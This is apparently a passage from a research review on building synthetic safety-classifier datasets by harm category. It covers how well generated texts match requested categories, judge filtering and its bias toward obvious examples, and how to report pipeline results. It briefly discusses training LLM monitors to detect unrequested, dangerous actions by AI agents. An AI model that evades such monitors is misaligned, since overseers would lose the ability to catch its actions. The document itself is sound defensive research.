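| 0.0001 | 40.2% |
| 0.001 | 36.3% |
| 0.01 | 27.5% |
| 0.1 | 15.9% |

A small weight removed almost none of the errors, but a large one removed more than half. Errors may have fallen because the images became easier examples of their category, or because fewer of them were off-category images that counted as errors. These explanations can't be separated, because the researchers checked conformity by eye and did not report what share of the images belonged to the requested category.

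Increasing the overall strength had the opposite effect. With λ fixed at 0.0001, the error rate rose from 40.2% at a strength of 10 to 73.8% at 50. Above 20, many more images no longer fitted their category, so some of the increase in errors probably came from these images rather than from difficult examples.

Yu and colleagues also retrained classifiers on real and generated images together. On new images from the same kinds of scene, their method raised the accuracy of all four classifiers they tested on this dataset by 1.8 to 3.4 points. Images from two older methods, which had no explicit constraint on the category, lowered the accuracy of all four by 1.1 to 4.6 points. The researchers attribute the drop to wrong labels, which is plausible, but the older methods' images were also of lower quality by the paper's own measure.

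Their method steers the generator while it produces an image and does not train it, but a team doing preference training faces the same choice when it decides which text in a pair is better. If the team ranks texts by a total score for category, realism and difficulty, a difficult off-category text can beat an easy text in the right category. A safer rule is to compare difficulty only between texts that people or a reliable judge have already placed in the requested category. The generator would learn nothing about the category from these pairs, so the team would need separate pairs for adherence.

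## How safety datasets are generated by category, and how misses are filtered out

Safety teams mostly deal with misses after generation instead of training the generator to avoid them. In six pipelines documented between 2024 and 2026, the teams generated large numbers of texts by requested category, then filtered, rewrote or relabelled them. Most of their checks test whether a text is harmful, so a harmful text in the wrong category can pass. None of the six teams gives a figure for how well the texts matched the requested categories in its account of how it generated the data.

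### Six pipelines compared

Some safety datasets define their harm categories in much more detail than others. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) trained a Polish-language safety classifier on five categories, each with a one-line definition. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) wrote a guideline for each of 19 categories and generated each category's prompts separately, at three levels of severity. For IBM's guard models, *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) divided four broad kinds of harm into 13 subcategories, split those into narrower topics, and gave the generator a description of each topic.

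Newer taxonomies have many more categories. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from a security laboratory at Ant Group, defines 185 types of risk to AI agents, and *HaloGuard 1.0* has 2,940 subcategories. But Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, needed only two classes for each of their synthetic datasets. For cybersecurity, they used a written policy on which requests to block and which to allow, and generated conversations of both kinds.

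A narrow description gives the generator more information, but the training labels are usually broader than the requested categories. *HaloGuard 1.0* groups its 2,940 subcategories under 75 labels, and *SingGuard-NSFA* groups its 185 types into seven domains. If a generator writes an example of a neighbouring subcategory under the same label, the label is still correct, but the requested subcategory has one example fewer than the team thinks.

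Seed examples play a limited part, although Ji and colleagues put many example prompts for each category in the generator's input. Padhi and colleagues used examples to generate harmless prompts that sound harmful, but only descriptions to generate ordinary harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* draws on about 161,000 real and benchmark prompts, mainly for their length, tone and vocabulary, while written subcategories determine what each generated text should be about.

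In the first round of *SingGuard-NSFA*, 74 generators receive only definitions. In the second round, each definition comes with one text from the first round as an example, or seed, which allows up to 11,840 different seeds for the 160 types of risky user request. The pipeline checks that a seed is risky but not that it belongs to the requested type, so a text could become the seed for a type it does not fit.

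| Pipeline | Categories | Examples given to the generator | Main check | Closest published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 19 | Numerous prompts per category | People and AI label questions together with their answers | Correlations between categories |
| Padhi and colleagues | Three-level taxonomy | None for ordinary harmful prompts | Three people label each of about 2,000 prompts and answers | Agreement between annotators |
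| *SingGuard-NSFA* | 185 | None, then one generated text | Two models test whether the text is risky | Labels in the final data |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | 2,940 | Real prompts, mainly for style | A judge compares the text with its specification | Size of the final data |
| Górski and colleagues | 5 | Style copied from a benchmark | Removal of refusals and duplicates | Refusals and blocked requests |
| Martin and Roger | Block or allow | Generated personas and scenarios | A stronger model's labels compared with the intended ones | Dialogs before and after filtering |

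Martin and Roger come closest to measuring fidelity. They had Claude Opus 4.5 grade each cybersecurity dialog on six yes-or-no questions, without telling it which side of the policy the generator had aimed for. They compared its answers with the intended side but do not report how often the two agreed. Filtering reduced 53,333 dialogs to 46,623, a loss of 12.6%. If every removed dialog was a mismatch and every mismatch was removed, agreement was about 87%. This is only a rough estimate, because the paper does not state the exact removal rule. The comparison also checks only which side of the policy a dialog falls on, so a request for one kind of cyberattack that produced another would count as a success.

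The human labels in Padhi and colleagues' project can't easily be used to calculate how often texts matched the requested category either. The generator's four broad categories were privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses, while the annotators chose from labels such as violence, profanity and "unethical behavior", with no label for misinformation. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 depending on the label, which is evidence that they labeled the texts consistently but doesn't show that the texts matched the requests.

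A team can also keep an off-category text and change its label. *SingGuard-NSFA* discards a text only if the annotating model disagrees with the generator's target about whether the text is risky at all. If a request for resource abuse (making an agent waste computing power) produces malicious code, the text stays in the data under the annotator's label. If the annotator is right, relabelling avoids training the classifier on a wrong label, but it doesn't add a text to the requested category. The final data have 13,477 queries labelled as resource abuse and 174,701 labelled as theft of sensitive information. Off-category generation may have contributed to this gap, but so may the number of risk types in each domain.

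In *HaloGuard 1.0*, the judge rewrites texts that drift from their specification instead of discarding them. This avoids generating a replacement and keeps the category full. However, the judge then writes some of the data, so the kind of example it treats as typical enters the training set. The team logs the rejected and rewritten records, and could use them to calculate how often each subcategory needed correction.

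Refusals are another kind of miss, and a simple filter can overlook them. *HaloGuard 1.0* used models to translate its data, and when one model refused in Swahili, a keyword filter built for English let the refusal through. The replacement filter compared each text with 16 standard refusals, using a model that represents meaning across languages. Refusals had similarity scores of 0.85 to 0.95 and real translations 0.40 to 0.61, so a cutoff of 0.72 separated the two groups.

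The provider's content filter blocked all but 14 of Górski and colleagues' 200 requests for self-harm texts. At that rate, 200 texts would have taken about 2,900 requests. The team respected the filter and built 200 short texts from templates instead. Texts from a well-designed template belong to the right category by construction, but they vary less because they share a few sentence structures.

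### When a generated text belongs to two categories

Górski and colleagues generated 272 texts for the sexual content category, and 171 of them (63%) are also labelled as crime. Part of this overlap comes from the taxonomy, which counts the sexualisation of minors as both sexual content and crime. The team did no annotation of its own, so the 63% reflects how it tagged the texts, not what independent readers found in them.

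If all 272 texts deserve the label for sexual content, fidelity is 100% when a match only needs the requested label, but 37% under the strict rule, which allows no other label. Filtering by the strict rule would discard the 171 texts with both labels, including those about the exploitation of children, which are among the most important for the classifier to recognise.

Categories overlap less in other generated data, at least when the labels are broad. In the final data for *SingGuard-NSFA*, 426,730 risky queries carry 520,989 domain labels, an average of 1.22 each, so at most 22% of the queries can have more than one. The 160 types beneath the five broad domains probably overlap more. Ji and colleagues noticed while designing their taxonomy that finer categories were harder to keep separate. Their labels for economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55, the highest they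 mention.

Missing second labels can do more damage than extra ones. If the 171 texts were labeled only as sexual content, a classifier that decides each category separately would be trained to treat all of them as not crime. A team with overlapping categories should therefore have its judge check every category, and keep a text if the judge's labels include the requested one.

### Pairs on either side of a boundary

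Several pipelines generate texts in pairs that are alike except for the feature that decides the label. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart that covers the same topic in much the same vocabulary but for a legitimate purpose. The counterpart of arson, for example, is fire investigation. The purpose comes from a fixed list of nine, including law, history, journalism and medicine. If a harmful subcategory has no counterpart, the software that assembles the dataset reports an error.

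The pairs are meant to stop a classifier from relying on keywords. When the same words appear in harmful and harmless texts, they no longer predict the label, so the classifier has to use something else, preferably the writer's intent. In the final dataset, 48% of the texts are harmless but close to a boundary, 35% are harmful, and 17% are ordinary harmless texts.

In an early version of the dataset, the team translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, and the classifier learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It confidently flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather. The team then translated both prompts in each pair. It also keeps each pair together when splitting the data, because a classifier trained on one prompt and tested on the other might do well or badly just by recognising the topic.

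These pairs teach a model to tell harmful from harmless text on one subject, but not to tell one harm category from another. Martin and Roger found evidence of this when they trained a model on harmful and permitted conversations about cybersecurity, using a question only about cyberattacks. Afterwards, the model also flagged conversations about chemical harm and misinformation. "Is this harmful?" and "Is this a cyberattack?" would have had nearly the same answers in the training data, so the model could answer correctly without learning the narrower question. Further training on general instructions largely corrected the problem.

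The classifiers in *SingGuard-NSFA* also train on texts from other harm categories. Each domain has its own small classifier, trained on up to three negative examples for each positive one. The negatives include harmless counterparts, texts from the other risk domains and ordinary harmless texts. The resource abuse classifier has 13,477 positives and 13,477 of each kind of negative. The procedure excludes texts from other domains that also carry the label for the classifier's own domain, since those would be false negatives. This works only if the annotating model has found every label.

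### How much filtering costs

Filtering can turn a mediocre generator into a good source of data, but it works much less well for a poor one. The earlier formula for the fidelity of filtered texts becomes a simple multiplication when written as odds:

θ′ / (1 − θ′) = [ θ / (1 − θ) ] · ( s / f )

Here θ and θ′ are the true fidelity before and after filtering. For a judge with a sensitivity s of 90% and a false-positive rate f of 10%, s / f is 9. If fidelity is 50% before filtering, the odds that a text is on category rise from 1:1 to 9:1, so 90% of the kept texts are. If it is 10%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so only half of the kept texts are.

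The share of generated texts that are both correct and kept is sθ. For a generator with 10% fidelity, this share is 9%, so it has to write about 11,100 texts to yield 1,000 correct ones after filtering. The table shows how many texts are needed at several levels of fidelity. The last row is for a generator that spreads its output evenly over 14 categories regardless of the request.

| Fidelity before filtering | Texts generated | Texts kept | Wrong texts kept | Kept texts on category |
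|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1,481 | 1,037 | 37 | 96% |
| 50% | 2,222 | 1,111 | 111 | 90% |
| 25% | 4,444 | 1,333 | 333 | 75% |
| 10% | 11,111 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 7% | 15,556 | 2,444 | 1,444 | 41% |

Generating 11,000 short texts is cheap for most teams, so the wrong labels are usually the bigger problem. Raising fidelity from 10% to 50% before filtering would reduce the number of wrong texts from 1,000 to 111. The yield can also be far lower than in these examples, as it was for hateful posts from one of Casula and Tonelli's prompted models.

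A second judge can help if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the first judge and its errors are independent, the odds that a kept text is on category increase ninefold again. At 10% fidelity, the share of kept texts that are on category rises from 50% to 90%, and 1,000 correct texts require about 12,300 generations. But judges often share mistakes. If the second judge accepts 70% of the first one's false positives instead of 10%, the share rises only to 56%. The two checking models in *SingGuard-NSFA* are both versions of Qwen3.5, so their errors may not be independent.

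The team can instead set a stricter threshold for the judge. Suppose this lowers its false-positive rate from 10% to 1% but also lowers its sensitivity from 90% to 60%. At 10% fidelity, 87% of the kept texts are then on category, and the team needs about 16,700 generations to get 1,000 correct texts. The data are much cleaner, but the judge now rejects 40% of the on-category texts, and these are unlikely to be a random sample.

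### Why filtering favours obvious examples

A judge is most likely to reject the on-category texts that are hard to classify. In an invented example, a generator writes 500 texts about fraud, 300 obvious and 200 borderline. At the ordinary threshold, the judge accepts 294 obvious and 156 borderline texts, a sensitivity of 90%. At the strict threshold, it accepts 270 obvious and 30 borderline texts, a sensitivity of 60%. Borderline texts make up 40% of the fraud texts before filtering, 35% after the ordinary filter and 10% after the strict one.

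A filter can also remove an entire kind of example. If the judge does not label investment scams as fraud, the filter will discard all of them, however many the generator writes. Neither the measured fidelity nor the number of kept texts would show that they are missing. A classifier trained on the kept texts would then learn a version of the fraud category that leaves out investment scams.

Results in *Beyond Static Benchmarks* suggest how severe this selection can be. The paper tested four detectors, including OpenAI's moderation system and two versions of Llama Guard, on generated harmful online comments. On average, the detectors flagged 31% of the comments based on categories of abuse and 13.5% of those based on trolling strategies, but language-model judges rated nearly all the comments harmful. Filtering with such a detector would have discarded most of the comments and kept the ones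 it could already recognise.

The share of comments flagged depends heavily on the detector. For the comments based on abuse categories, it ranged from 0.8% with Llama Guard 2 to 66% with Google's Perspective API. Some comments were probably rejected because not every detector has a category that corresponds to trolling. The detectors also missed many human-written comments from the same kinds of source. They flagged 63% of an existing set of abusive comments and 24% to 29% of two sets of trolling comments.

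A filter can only remove texts, so variety has to come from the requests. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, giving the generators a persona description increased the vocabulary of their trolling comments from 4,000–4,700 words to 6,800–6,900, depending on the model. Ji and colleagues added variety to chatbot answers by generating ten extra versions of each with more randomness, then choosing good ones that differed from one another. *SingGuard-NSFA* limits each risk type to about 1,000 texts in its second round and balances them across its 74 generators so that no one model's style dominates.

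Some selection happens before any judge reads the text. Martin and Roger instructed their generator to write clear-cut cases and avoid grey areas. This should raise agreement between intended and assigned labels, but it also removes the cases a classifier most needs to practice on. High agreement on such data would partly reflect how easy the request was.

A team can have people label uncertain texts instead of discarding them. Padhi and colleagues used an early version of their guard model to classify about 11,000 chatbot answers from existing conversations, then had people label 1,000 whose classifications were least certain. For generated text, this method would keep borderline examples that a strict filter would discard, but it takes more human time, and annotators may disagree about many of the texts.

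### Whether filtered data make better classifiers

Classifiers trained on filtered data can do well, but the available results do not isolate the effect of the filter. Martin and Roger trained a classifier on their clear-cut, filtered cybersecurity conversations and tested it on a different task, detecting unrequested and dangerous actions by AI agents. This training provided 75% of the improvement that training on agent transcripts did. Without a classifier trained on the unfiltered conversations for comparison, we can't tell whether filtering helped, hurt or made no difference.

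Wullach and colleagues' work on hate speech has the same limit. Adding filtered generated posts improved their classifiers compared with human-labelled data alone, but that comparison combines the effects of generating more data and of filtering it. Górski and colleagues attribute their classifier's recovery on an unfamiliar benchmark to synthetic data together with a correction to the classifier's probabilities. They wrote the synthetic texts in the benchmark's commanding style, so style could also explain part of the gain.

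A direct test would be to train the same classifier on three equal-sized sets of texts from one generator. The first would be a random sample of its output, labeled with the requested categories. The second would be a sample that had passed the filter, and the third a random sample of the texts that people had confirmed as on category. Comparing results from the first two sets would show the net effect of filtering. Comparing the second and third would show how much the judge's errors and its bias toward obvious texts harm the classifier. The test data should include borderline examples written by people, because a test set of filtered texts would hide how much filtering narrows the training data.

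### Why the published results can't rank the pipelines

The pipelines differ in their taxonomies, generators, languages, judges and amounts of data, so any of these could explain why one classifier outperforms another. The teams also test on different benchmarks. The smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model has an average F1 of 90.9% on seven public benchmarks. All four *SingGuard-NSFA* models reach at least 94%, but on benchmarks built with a version of their own data pipeline. The largest scores 91.3% on a benchmark adapted from other teams' data.

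A classifier can also score highly without distinguishing well between categories. In Górski and colleagues' main benchmark, 97% of the texts are labelled as crime, so a classifier that labels every text only as crime has a micro-averaged F1 of 0.91. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier that was 93% accurate at separating safe from unsafe text but matched the reference categories exactly only 71.3% of the time. They attribute part of the remaining error to annotators' biases and to overlap between the categories.

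Most failures also go unreported. Final datasets contain only the texts that passed filtering, and usually only the categories for which the generator produced enough of them. Górski and colleagues are unusual in reporting how many requests were blocked (186). Without such counts, readers can't tell whether a dataset with 1,000 texts in each category came from a generator that needed 1,100 attempts for every category or from one that needed 1,100 for fraud and 50,000 for privacy violations.

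Teams could fix this by reporting, for each category, how many texts they requested, how many the generator refused or the provider blocked, how many the judge found harmless, how many it placed in another category, and how many they kept. Teams that rewrite or relabel texts would also need to report the original judgement. This would take little extra work if the pipeline already logs rejected texts.
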